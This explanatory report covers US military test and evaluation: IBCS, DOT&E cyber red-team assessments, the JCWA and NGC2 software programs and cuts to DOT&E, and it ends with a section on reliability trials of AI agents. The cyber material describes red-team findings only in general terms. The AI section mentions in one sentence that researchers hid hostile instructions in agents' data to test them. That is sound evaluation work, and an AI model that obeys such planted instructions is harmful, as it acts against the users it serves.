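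DOT&E expected testing to end by March 2026 and planned to report its verdicts in another classified report. No verdict appears to have been made public by early December. In July Northrop Grumman said that IBCS was in full-rate production and that US forces in both regions had it. In September Shephard's *Northrop Grumman pushing ahead with smaller Integrated Battle Command System* described it as in service in Poland and still being introduced to US forces. These reports show that the Army is fielding the system, but not how it performed in the test.

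The Army also seems more satisfied with its simulations than DOT&E has been. GAO had recommended that the Army consider building a digital twin of IBCS, a virtual copy of both the software and the hardware. In June 2026 the Army gave GAO an assessment concluding that its existing modelling and simulation were sufficient. GAO, which had asked only for an assessment, closed the recommendation.

The next difficulty is combining the new equipment. DOT&E expected the Army's 2026 test campaign to be the first chance to connect several new radars and launchers to the same IBCS network. WebWire reported that in late April, IBCS worked with the new launcher and an upgraded Sentinel radar in one live firing, and with the LTAMDS radar in another.

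## Cyberattack tests on military networks

The Army's simulated missile raids test how well IBCS protects the places it defends. An enemy can also attack the network itself by breaking into its computers, and weakness against such attacks was the main reason DOT&E gave for poor survivability ratings in fiscal 2025. Testers first look for cyber weaknesses with the developer's help. Later, a red team attacks the network while real operators and defenders do their jobs.

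### With the developer's help, then without it

In a memorandum, DOT&E (2014) replaced a six-step process with the two stages and kept them separate from security certification, in which officials check that a system has the required safeguards. A system can have all of them and still be easy to break into if they are set up badly. Most of the systems and networks that DOT&E assessed met the main compliance criteria, according to DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* for fiscal 2016, but red teams kept breaking into military networks.

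In the cooperative assessment, testers work with the developer and the people who run the system. They can ask how the design works and do not have to avoid detection. They list the weaknesses they find, and if they do so early enough, the developer can make repairs before the red team arrives.

In the adversarial assessment, the red team imitates a particular kind of enemy and tries to disrupt a unit's work. The operators carry on with their mission while the defenders try to notice the attack, stop it and restore whatever it damaged. The Marine Corps put a new version of its amphibious combat vehicle through a cooperative assessment in June 2024 and an adversarial one in May 2025, according to DOT&E, which left eleven months for repairs between the two.

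DOT&E's *Cybersecurity OTE Guidance* (2018) lists what testers need besides the equipment and its operators: maintainers, network defenders, administrators, the help desk, training, manuals and the other systems that exchange information with the one under test. The help desk matters because a user whose screen behaves strangely will probably call it first, and its response can determine how long an intruder stays.

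The neighbouring systems matter because an attacker can come through them. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* for fiscal 2018 describes an assessment in which one red team got into one command's network, and a second red team used that success to attack another command whose network trusted the first. An assessment of the second command alone could have missed the danger. DOT&E also looked at networks several decades old and widely believed to be safe from modern attacks. It found that later technology updates, which were not in the original design and security plan, could give an attacker a way in.

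Testers normally examine the ability to protect the system, detect an intruder, respond and recover. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), if the defenders miss the attack, the test team tells them about it so that it can still observe their response. A real attacker would not warn them, so the evaluators have to record whether the defenders detected the attack themselves or were told about it.

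### Measuring the mission

In an April 2018 memo quoted by Inside Defense, DOT&E said these tests are meant to assess whether a system enables operators "to execute critical missions and tasks" in the expected environment. Testers cannot determine this by counting the system's flaws.

Suppose testers find 40 flaws in one headquarters network and 3 in another. With no attack under way, each headquarters gets 18 of its 20 artillery orders through on time. Under attack, the first gets 17 through, because most of its flaws are in systems unrelated to artillery. The second gets only 6 through, because one of its three flaws lets the red team delay messages. Judging the networks by flaw count would wrongly favor the second. Without the results from the test with no attack, the evaluators could not tell whether the second headquarters had lost its orders to the red team or to bad radios.

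Measures of how quickly a red team breaks in have a similar weakness. A test official told GAO that a determined enemy could spend months or years on a system, so it hardly matters whether a step takes hours or days.

Measuring the mission has the drawback that the result depends on the people as well as the network. The same equipment with better defenders may produce a very different result. In fiscal 2025, Navy ships reported more cyber incidents when red teams attacked them, which DOT&E counted as an improvement. It credited a team of specialist defenders aboard, who had circulated prepared responses before each assessment. That is good practice if the specialists sail with the ships in wartime. Otherwise, the result has the same problem as the 2017 WIN-T test, in which an expert contractor had configured the firewall.

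### GAO's review of weapon systems

GAO's 2018 review is the most detailed public account of what red teams have achieved. The auditors read selected test reports from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials from nine large programs. The auditors found that operational testers routinely discovered flaws that could stop a mission, and often needed only simple tools. In one test, two people got into a system within an hour and fully controlled it within a day. Another team displayed a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

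Some systems did better. One kept out attackers working from a distance, though not people with physical access to it.

Defenders were poor at detecting attacks, and the attackers' skill had little to do with it. One test team worked unnoticed for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately noisy. When testers briefly knocked out one system, its operators did not suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal. On another system, the alarm correctly identified the intruders, but the operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red.

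In the last two cases, an ordinary problem with reliability or usability hid the attack. An engineer who checked only the alarm would have found that it worked. The crashes would have appeared in a suitability report, where few readers would have seen them as a security weakness. Workstations that froze as often as those of IBCS did in 2016 might hide an intruder in the same way.

Many of the flaws were old, as were many of the problems DOT&E counted in fiscal 2016. One program had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and the test team used the same ones to take control again. Program officials said they had a solution but that for some reason nobody had put it in place, and they blamed the contractor.

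Some officials dismissed the results as unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would have. The test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that enemies have far more time and money than testers do, and that the extra information makes up for some of the difference. This reply is reasonable if the tests are meant to show what a capable enemy could do. The officials' objection would be stronger if GAO had used the results to estimate how often ordinary attackers succeed, but it did not. GAO chose its nine programs deliberately, so the review cannot show what share of all weapons had such weaknesses.

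Other officials were confident about systems that no red team had ever attacked. They pointed to the safeguards they had installed.

### Borrowing an exercise

The networks at a working headquarters keep changing after an acquisition program's operational test ends. Since fiscal 2003, on instructions from Congress, DOT&E has also assessed those networks through what it now calls the Cyber Assessment Program. It does this mainly during large exercises held by the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region such as the Pacific or a field such as transport. These exercises already have a staff, a scenario and an enemy, and the program adds red teams and people to record what happens.

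This makes the assessments cheap. DOT&E's *FY20 Cybersecurity* put the cost of a large exercise at $8 million to $18 million and the cost of an assessment within it at $400,000 to $800,000, so the assessment adds about 2% to 10%. In fiscal 2025 the program assessed mission effects during 16 exercises. At 2020 prices, those assessments would cost at most $12.8 million, whereas staging 16 large exercises just for the testers would cost at least $128 million.

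The tests cost little because they take place during exercises that commanders pay for as training. A red team that shut down the network on the first morning would waste several million dollars' worth of that training. In 2011 the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the commands to assess their critical missions under realistic cyberattack within three years. Exercise planners began to admit red teams, but the commands did not treat cyber defence as a training objective, so they severely restricted what the red teams could do.

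The restrictions have loosened slowly. Ten years after the order, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2022 noted that most exercises allowed some cyberattacks but seldom allowed effects that would put real stress on leaders and operators. In fiscal 2025 the commands were still cautious and allowed only controlled, low-impact effects.

To get around this, the program places specialists with the exercise's controllers. The specialists work out what a successful intrusion would have done to the mission, and the controllers write that effect into the scenario, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2023. Suppose a red team reaches a server that schedules fuel deliveries but isn't allowed to alter it. The controllers could announce that the fuel has gone to the wrong airfield, which tests the staff's response without damaging anything. But the size of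 the simulated damage is partly an expert's judgement, and the staff can't practise finding a fault on the server because the red team didn't create one.

An exercise also lacks most of the controls an experimenter would want. The scenario usually runs only once, and no second headquarters goes through the same week without a red team, so nobody can subtract the delays that would have occurred anyway. The planners may also change the enemy's moves halfway through to suit the training. DOT&E reported that commands which regularly trained under cyberattack were better at sustaining their missions, with fewer losses. The training may well be the cause, but commands that volunteer for it may also have had better defenders to begin with.

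The restrictions most limit what tests can show about recovery. DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity* recorded very few instances of a unit recovering from an attack, partly because most tests and exercises did not allow a red team to cause major damage. Detection and recovery, if they happened at all, could also take longer than the exercise, so the assessment could end before a unit had rebuilt its network.

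Some of this work can move to a cyber range, an isolated copy of a network that red teams may damage freely. DOT&E wrote in 2016 that ranges might be the only acceptable place to fully imitate an attack by an advanced state. Ranges restore testers' ability to repeat a scenario, but, as with the Navy's shore laboratories, someone has to show that the copy behaves like the original.

### Better defences or weaker attackers

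In fiscal 2016 DOT&E reported that most operational tests had found significant vulnerabilities and limits on how well systems could sustain their missions or recover quickly. In recent years a few programs and networks had, for the first time, held off red teams imitating attackers of limited skill. But red teams imitating moderately skilled attackers, or even weaker ones, still routinely got in and stayed undetected for long periods.

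Two years later, red teams were more often having trouble getting in or keeping their access. DOT&E welcomed this but estimated that defences were not improving faster than the attackers. It attributed the red teams' difficulties both to better defences and to the teams having too little time to prepare the range of attacks that the enemy they were imitating would have used. The best teams were overworked, and some were not available for assessments at all. The Army's main red team took part in more than 200 events that year.

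In fiscal 2019, DOT&E reported that red teams were falling further behind the states they were supposed to imitate. Most teams performed at a moderate level or below, and none could routinely perform like an advanced state. Several certified teams had lost so much skill that DOT&E could no longer use them effectively.

So changes in the number of failed attacks are hard to interpret. As with WIN-T's reliability requirement, the standard may have dropped between tests, and a better result could mean stronger defences or a weaker attack. Having one team of constant skill attack the same networks every few years would be a good way to tell which, but experienced team members kept leaving for better-paid jobs in industry.

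Some of the improvement seems to be real. An analysis of exercises from fiscal 2014 to 2017 found that defenders were getting better at detecting red teams. In fiscal 2022, red teams at two or more commands could not break in, or could not move around the network even after the assessors had given them access. Stopping a red team that already has access is more impressive, because the result does not depend on the team's skill at getting through the outer defences.

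That result was not typical. In fiscal 2023, outer defences were effective at most of the commands and services DOT&E assessed, but red teams that got past them generally succeeded and harmed the mission. An enemy with enough time will probably get past the outer defences too.

DOT&E found that trained and properly equipped defenders were the most important factor in whether a mission survived an attack, but many critical missions lacked them. Its definition of defenders included weapon operators and commanders who know how to recognize an attack and respond to it. The finding about defenders fits GAO's accounts of ignored alarms, and scanning the software could not have revealed it.

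Both the 2022 and 2023 assessments also found that fairly simple attacks delivered by radio, outside the computer networks that defenders usually watch, caused major disruptions to missions. Military cyber strategy and most red-team tools had concentrated on internet-style networks. Evidence that defences on those networks were improving therefore did not show much about the security of aircraft, ships and vehicles that an enemy could reach by radio. DOT&E has since developed ways to reproduce some of these attacks' effects safely on aircraft flying in exercises.

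By fiscal 2025 the program supported more than 70 events a year, including nine in which teams tested the physical security of buildings. DOT&E again reported that red teams were finding it harder to gain and keep access, and again asked for more resources for the teams. It also found that links between systems and networks magnified the risk from a weakness in any one of them. Moving several missions onto the same cloud services had put many risks in one place. AI is adding to the testers' work, and in fiscal 2025 the program held three working groups on how to assess and attack AI-enabled systems.

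### Repairs

The program's assessors explain how they got in, help the owners repair the weakness and come back to check the repair. DOT&E calls this cycle "find-fix-verify". After one assessment in fiscal 2018, the leaders of a major command told their superiors that its missions might be at risk and made repairs a top priority. Within 60 days the command had fixed every weakness the assessors had identified, and the assessors had verified the repairs.

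The command probably differed from the program that fixed 1 in 20 flaws because its leaders had both the authority and the motive to get flaws fixed. They depended on the network and could order people to work on it. The weapon program relied on a contractor, and the flaws would harm soldiers who did not yet have the equipment.

DOT&E wrote in 2023 that commands almost always did better in later assessments. Some of that improvement may apply only to the attacks the assessors had already explained, so later assessments should include some new attacks.

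### What a failed attack proves

Red teams can only test the systems they are allowed to attack. One weapon system that GAO reviewed used its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. In other tests, the links to outside systems were limited or simulated. The military has since moved critical missions and classified data to commercial clouds, and in 2022 its contracts did not let it independently assess the parts of the cloud that the vendors own. By 2023, newer contracts required access for these assessments, but limited access was still preventing them.

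Even permission to test a system may not be enough to get usable data on it. The Air Force's air operations centres, which plan and direct air campaigns, are getting new software called Block 20. It was present at the test sites in both fiscal 2024 and 2025, but DOT&E reported that operational constraints, decisions by system administrators and poor support from the program office kept testers from collecting usable data on it.

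Time is the other big limit. Most assessments last from a few days to a few weeks, and one in GAO's review lasted only 41 hours. Take an invented red team that needs 500 working hours on average to find a way into a certain network. If its chance of success is the same in every hour, the chance that it gets in within *t* hours is

1 − e^(−*t*/500).

| Time on the network | Chance of getting in |
|---|---|
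| 41 hours | 8% |
| Two working weeks (80 hours) | 15% |
| Six working months (1,040 hours) | 88% |

The network is equally insecure in all three rows, but in a 41-hour test the attack would usually fail and the program manager would be reassured. The constant rate is a simplification, since a real team learns as it goes and may run out of ideas, but the difference between two weeks and six months is too large for that to matter much.

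In response, DOT&E has left some red teams on the networks for much longer. In the Pacific and northern commands, these teams found serious weaknesses that more than ten years of short exercises had missed. One operation in fiscal 2023 lasted about six months, used three red teams and covered two commands' exercises. The teams that had gained access in advance passed it to the teams playing the enemy in the exercise, so the exercise teams didn't have to spend their one or two weeks breaking in. There were six such campaigns in fiscal 2025.

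Longer tests do not make up for testers' limited skill. If a network resists a moderately skilled team for six months, the result shows only that it can resist attackers of that skill, and the enemy will choose a method of attack that the testers did not try. DOT&E warned that assessments with a weak imitation of the enemy may give units "a false sense of confidence".

Outsiders have even less information, because DOT&E's report on each command and service it assesses is classified. The public reports give the number of events and describe defences as improved, effective or lacking, but they omit the share of attacks that succeeded and the number of missions that failed. GAO could not name the systems in its examples. Publishing a success rate for each level of attacker, combined across many systems, would help an enemy much less than publishing a list of unrepaired weaknesses, and it would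 let Congress check whether defences are improving.

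## Military software that changes faster than it is tested

US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks, is combining six sets of software and equipment into the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA). Separate teams update the components on separate schedules, and nobody ran an operational test of the whole system in fiscal 2024 or 2025. The Army is building its next battlefield network in a similar way, with new software every few weeks.

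### Six components, six schedules

JCWA is a system of systems. DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)* lists its parts for fiscal 2025:

- Unified Platform, a set of cloud applications with a large shared data store
- Joint Cyber Command and Control, which shows commanders what is happening and helps them manage their forces
- the Persistent Cyber Training Environment, where teams rehearse
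- the Joint Common Access Platform, the infrastructure for carrying out operations
- a changing collection of tools
- sensors

Testing varied across these parts. The training environment had regular operational tests. Testers had only begun the tests needed to judge whether the command software was useful, and most tests of the access platform covered its resistance to cyberattack. The services' test agencies could not keep up with the updates, so the services fielded many capabilities after too little testing. DOT&E did not have enough data to judge, even provisionally, whether the whole architecture was effective, suitable or survivable.

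Cyber Command had also not finished writing requirements for the combined system, though DOT&E had been urging it to do so since fiscal 2023. Without those requirements, testers have no agreed account of what the six parts should achieve together. DOT&E approved a test strategy late in fiscal 2025 and asked for regular, dedicated operational tests starting in fiscal 2026.

### How a passing result expires

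A test result applies to the versions that the testers ran. Suppose a data store records events in local time, and a command display adds five hours to convert them to universal time. Both pass their tests. The data store's team then switches it to universal time, and the new version passes its tests too. The display still adds five hours, so every event now appears five hours late. The display has not changed, but its test result no longer holds because it depended on the data store sending local time.

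With six components, this can happen often. Suppose each one gets a new release every 30 days on average, at random times. The chance that none of them changes within *t* days is

e^(−6*t*/30).

The chance that the combination stays unchanged through a two-week test is 6%, so it would almost always be out of date before the analysts had finished. Even if each component changed only once every 90 days, the chance would be 39%. Testers can freeze the software during a test, as the Navy did when it certified combinations of versions for its battle groups, but the results start to go out of date when the freeze ends.

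Some software changes invalidate far more test results than others. A new message format may affect every component that reads the message, whereas a new button colour leaves nearly all the old results valid. Engineers sometimes misjudge which tests a change has invalidated, as the Missile Defense Agency did with its changes to THAAD.

Software companies reduce this risk with regression testing, which means running a fixed set of automatic checks after every change. These checks take little effort to repeat because a computer runs them, but a field test that requires a brigade can't be repeated every week.

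### The leaked memo

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is meant to replace separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace with applications that share the same data. The applications rely on a common data layer, the computers that store and process the data, and the radios and satellite links that carry it. The technology company Anduril won a contract in July 2025 to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. Lockheed Martin built a second version. Zach Kramer, who runs Anduril's mission command office, described a cycle of three weeks of development followed by a field trial, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time since July* (2025).

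On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a chief technology officer at Army headquarters, signed an internal memo saying that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) gives the memo's main findings. Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. The Army had not assessed the security of some outside companies' applications. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three more each had over 200 unassessed vulnerabilities. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* also quotes Chiulli's complaint of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight.

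The memo leaked about a month later. Collins (2025) reported that the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the service had worked with the developer to triage and mitigate the vulnerabilities. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said its own platform had no vulnerabilities. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had simply turned on existing software features that the first prototype had not used.

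This explanation is plausible for the missing access controls and logs. It would not cover faults in other companies' code, which somebody would have to examine one by one. "Mitigate" can also mean reducing the risk from a vulnerability without removing the fault. The Army may have done all the necessary work, but it does not seem to have published a retest, so outsiders have to weigh specific findings against a general assurance that those findings are out of date.

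Anduril's reply raises a fair point, because an unfavourable result can go out of date in a few weeks, just as a favourable one can. The new version then needs its own test.

Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the memo itself. He told reporters that "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business" and that the right people could have settled the matter in a conversation. A conversation may well be quicker, but it leaves no record that a later tester or Congress could use to check the repairs.

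### From artillery drills to a whole division

The 4th Infantry Division tried Anduril's version at Ivy Sting, a series of roughly monthly events in Colorado. At the third event, the division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives, according to The Washington Times (2025). One piece of software, which had not been due until January, was not ready.

The Army Test and Evaluation Command wrote detailed reports on several events, and GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) summarises one from January and February 2026. The evaluators found the radio and satellite links resilient and effective, "while not stressed to the fullest capacity". The qualification matters because WIN-T's line-of-sight radio also met its requirement when one link had as much of the channel as it needed. The evaluators left several difficult subjects for later events, including poor connections between the data layer and the cloud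 and the system's ability to survive new threats.

The largest trial so far took place in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, in the California desert, during Project Convergence Capstone 6. About 10,000 soldiers from the division took part, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), and they fought a dedicated opposing force for nine continuous days. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that more than 100 assessors recorded the results. The staff also simulated neighbouring divisions, whose messages added traffic that the organisers could increase as needed. This is a sensible way to load a network without paying for more divisions. The simulation staff were still working on a fuller imitation of blocked and intermittent connections, which they hoped to have ready for the next experiment.

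The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said the shared picture of friendly and enemy positions had "really worked" and had helped units move and fire faster, according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026). Soldiers found the location tracking useful, but they told DefenseScoop that connections failed fairly often, some applications did not show all the data they needed, and hardware overheated. A few cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

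Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that some troops kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. It also reported that, during recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. This suggests that access controls and monitoring have improved since the memo, although one quarantined application is much weaker evidence than a red team's failure to break in would be.

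On the last day of the exercise, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to scale across the force, though the assessors are unlikely to have finished analysing nine days of data by then. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), Ellis called NGC2 "functional but not optimized".

The exercise had much of what an operational test needs, including ordinary soldiers, a realistic opponent and a full division. But the public has no measurements from it, such as the reliability figures that DOT&E published for WIN-T and IBCS. DefenseScoop described the connection trouble as "semi-frequent", which is not a figure that can be compared with next year's. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report has no entry on NGC2, perhaps because the prototype was only a few months old when that year ended.

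Meanwhile, NGC2 keeps changing. In October 2026 the Army awarded contracts worth $93.6 million to nine companies for applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). It also gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to continue developing the data layer (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). If the money is available, the Army wants NGC2 across I Corps, which oversees troops in the Indo-Pacific, by the end of fiscal 2027.

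### The case for testing all the time

The traditional sequence of military software tests is too slow for AI, according to Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The Air Force used to upgrade its large software systems in blocks every couple of years, which left time for developmental and operational tests of each block. Shanahan said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that updates to AI may come in "hours and days, not months and years". He suggested that in wartime, specially qualified members of a unit might have to test updates themselves.

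The Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024) recommended continuous development and testing, along with continuous assessment of what adversaries can do. The board also wanted testing to extend into training and operations, because people learn a great deal about a system after its formal tests end.

Simple arithmetic supports this view. Suppose an update introduces a serious fault at a random point in the year. A yearly operational test, however good, will take six months on average to find it. A much weaker weekly test, with a 20% chance of catching the fault each time, will find it in about five weeks on average. But this assumes that each weekly test could catch the fault. If the fault appears only when a whole division is using the network, and the weekly test uses ten vehicles, the weekly test will never find it.

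When Hegseth announced his acquisition reforms in November 2025, he said the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Military Times. Troops are also in danger while they wait for a better network, as the Army argued when it fielded WIN-T.

DOT&E has moved in the same direction. Carroll Quade, then its acting head, wrote in its March 2026 report that testers would have to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. The office planned to use data from contractors' tests and early use in the field, and to work with industry to build diagnostics into the software.

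### Who should run the tests

Critics of the reforms mostly accept the need for frequent testing. Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin, two former directors of DOT&E, support continuous testing and more automation, but in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025) they objected to cutting experienced, independent testers before anyone had reliable tools to replace them. They also argued that cutting tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they do not know.

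In a later paper, *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (2026), Schmidt, Guertin and John Robert, a software engineer, give some reasons to doubt that the tools are ready. They report that much of the automation needed for realistic testing is still at the prototype stage. The F-35 program had to abandon its first design for a combat simulator and start again. By the time the replacement worked, the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft, and the faults that testers then found cost more to correct. In the Navy's Project Overmatch, engineers sent out new software quickly, but checking that it worked with other systems at scale took much longer.

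Although the two former directors can be expected to defend their old office, their concern about independence is reasonable, because programs already knew about most of the problems that DOT&E counted in fiscal 2016. Continuous testing will add to a program's list of known faults, but the program manager may still underrate a serious one, especially if the department judges managers by how fast they deliver. Shanahan, too, warned that fear of losing to China could push the services to field systems that would not work as intended.

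Both camps want testers involved earlier, but progress has been slow. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for involving testers and users early and testing in repeated rounds. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven and partly with five. By August 2026 it had addressed none of them, according to the letter from the Office of Senator Warren.

### The cuts to DOT&E

Hegseth's order of May 2025 came before the acquisition reforms, but it has affected who can check their results. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that he expected the reorganisation to save $300 million a year as well as remove functions he considered redundant. GAO's totals differ from the staff numbers that the press reported at the time because GAO counted authorised civilian posts.

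| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |

The office has restored most of the cyber posts. The land warfare group, which would presumably oversee a network such as NGC2, has about a quarter of its former posts. DOT&E also abolished a directorate that covered networks, space and missile defence.

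The order ended contractors' support within a week. One contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the department's store of test data, and GAO found that this disrupted DOT&E's access to the data for about two months. The office also lost expertise in electronic warfare and some of the secure rooms its staff needed for classified work. By February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the faster "middle tier" route.

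GAO concluded that troops now face a greater risk of receiving weapons with undocumented faults, but it relied largely on interviews with DOT&E's remaining staff, who have reasons to dislike the cuts. The auditors did not confirm any case of such a weapon reaching troops. That is only slightly reassuring after a year, because the cuts shrank the office that would normally document the faults. The drop in the number of programs under oversight makes the loss of oversight look larger than it was, since some of those programs had finished testing and others had merged or ended.

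The Pentagon has not published an analysis that would settle the question. Congress told DOT&E to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office missed the deadline and had still not delivered the report in May 2026. In June it was analysing its workforce and workload.

### Does continuous testing find the same faults?

In one encouraging example from NGC2, an early version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders complained, and the companies changed the software so that soldiers could log in once. A traditional operational test might have revealed this problem years later, when a redesign would have cost more. GAO described a similar result with an interim Army network, where trials in mud and forest led to recommendations for tougher, waterproof equipment.

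These cases support frequent trials with real soldiers, but tell us little about automated tests or about the faults that small trials miss.

Josh Wallin, a researcher at CNAS, gave Air & Space Forces Magazine an example of what a simulation can miss. An AI program for aerial dogfighting easily beat a human pilot in a simulator. When the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency put it in a real aircraft with a safety pilot aboard, the pilots switched it off because of the same manoeuvres that had excited its developers. The simulator had not tested whether a pilot would let the program keep flying.

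Reliability is also difficult to test when software changes every week. For example, showing that IBCS met its endurance requirement would take a failure-free run of more than nine weeks, which is longer than any weekly version would last. Testers could add up the hours from nine or ten versions, but they would have to assume that the updates had not changed the system's reliability, which is one of the things they need to find out. If each update restarts the system, the restarts can also hide faults that take many days to build up.

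The most useful evidence would be a direct comparison. A program would test its software continuously in the usual way, then freeze one version and hand it to independent operational testers who had not seen the list of known faults. Suppose that continuous testing had found 60 faults still present in that version, and that the operational testers found 25, of which 15 were already on the list. Continuous testing would have caught 15 of the 25, or 60%, of what the operational test found. A standard method for estimating the size of animal populations from two samples then gives a total of

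60 × 25 / 15 = 100 faults.

Together, the two methods would have found 60 + 25 − 15 = 70 faults, leaving about 30 undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the faults are equally easy to find and that the two methods find them independently. Both methods would probably miss a fault that appears only when a full division operates under heavy jamming, so the true number could be higher. Testers should also compare the methods separately on faults that could stop a mission, because a long list of minor faults could make either method look good.

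No such comparison appears to be public for JCWA or NGC2. The Army could probably run one fairly soon, since it should already have the first list from a year of trials.

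## Trials of AI agents under realistic conditions

Researchers have begun to test AI agents under some of the conditions that ordinary benchmarks leave out. In studies from 2025 and 2026, they repeated the same question many times, put agents into teams, gave them customers and competitors, let other people talk to them for two weeks, and hid hostile instructions in their data. Most studies added only one or two of these conditions. They are therefore less realistic than an Army field test, where heat, distance, inexperienced users and a hostile force can all be present at once, but the cause of a failure is easier to identify.

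### Repeating the same task

Most benchmark scores count one try at each task. A company that uses an agent for the same job every day also needs to know how often it will succeed every time. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each run and the runs are independent, the chance that eight runs all succeed is

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%.

Agents with the same average success rate can differ in how easy they are to manage. Suppose one agent always completes nine of its ten tasks and always fails the tenth, while another fails each task one time in ten. Both average 90%. The first succeeds eight times out of eight on 90% of the tasks, and its owner can give the tenth task to a person. The second is harder to manage because nobody knows which runs to check. Evaluators can distinguish the two agents only by repeating the tasks.

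Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, did this with 18 current models. They wrote 136 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each task came in four versions that differed in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. The researchers ran each of the 544 prompts six times and counted the correct runs, *c*. The chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct is

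C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

which is 1 for six correct runs, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and zero for fewer. Multiplying the results for the four versions gives the chance that all sixteen tries succeed. A model that makes one mistake in the 24 runs of a task is right 96% of the time, but it scores only 1/3 on this stricter measure.

| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All sixteen | All sixteen, if tries were independent (calculated) |
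|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The top five models scored 96 to 98% on one try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on all sixteen tries. Small differences between models on one try became large when all sixteen had to succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on the first measure and by 29 points on the second.

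The models still did far better than the independence calculation predicts, because their mistakes were concentrated on particular prompts. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the rest came from prompts it sometimes got right. GPT-6.2 Astra's results hardly varied between runs of the same prompt, so repeating a prompt revealed almost nothing new about the model. Changing the details of the prompt revealed more. Among the best twelve models, a task that caused any trouble usually did so in only one of its four versions.

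These percentages don't describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, and nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. People are not perfectly consistent either. On the original version of each task, a single human volunteer was right 91% of the time, which is lower than the best models scored on one try. No volunteer was asked to repeat a task sixteen times.

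The test also used single questions, without tools, so it measured models rather than agents. An ordinary single-agent benchmark could reveal the same inconsistency if evaluators ran each task several times, varied its details and published the results for each task. This would require more computing time but not a new environment.

### Fifty steps in a row

A long job multiplies the opportunities for error, even if the agent does it only once. If each step has a 99% chance of success, and any slip ruins the job, the chance of completing 50 steps is

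0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

This is the arithmetic of the Army's 72-hour missions, with steps in place of hours.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that every slip makes the job fail. An agent that runs its own program and sees an error message can correct the mistake. If it catches and repairs half of its slips, the chance of finishing rises to about 78%, and if it repairs nine in ten, to about 95%. For long jobs, getting better at noticing mistakes can therefore help as much as making fewer of them.

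The steps are also unlikely to be independent. An agent that misreads the request at the start may carry out the next 49 steps perfectly and still produce the wrong thing. The score on a benchmark of 50-step tasks already includes these effects, whatever the right formula is. But each task starts in a fresh environment, so the score leaves out the effects of mistakes in earlier tasks.

AI agents' consistency seems to be improving more slowly than their average performance. Kelly and colleagues cite early 2026 work by Rabanser and colleagues that found this pattern on several agent benchmarks.

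### Copies that fail together

A common way to make an unreliable part safer is to have several of them. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

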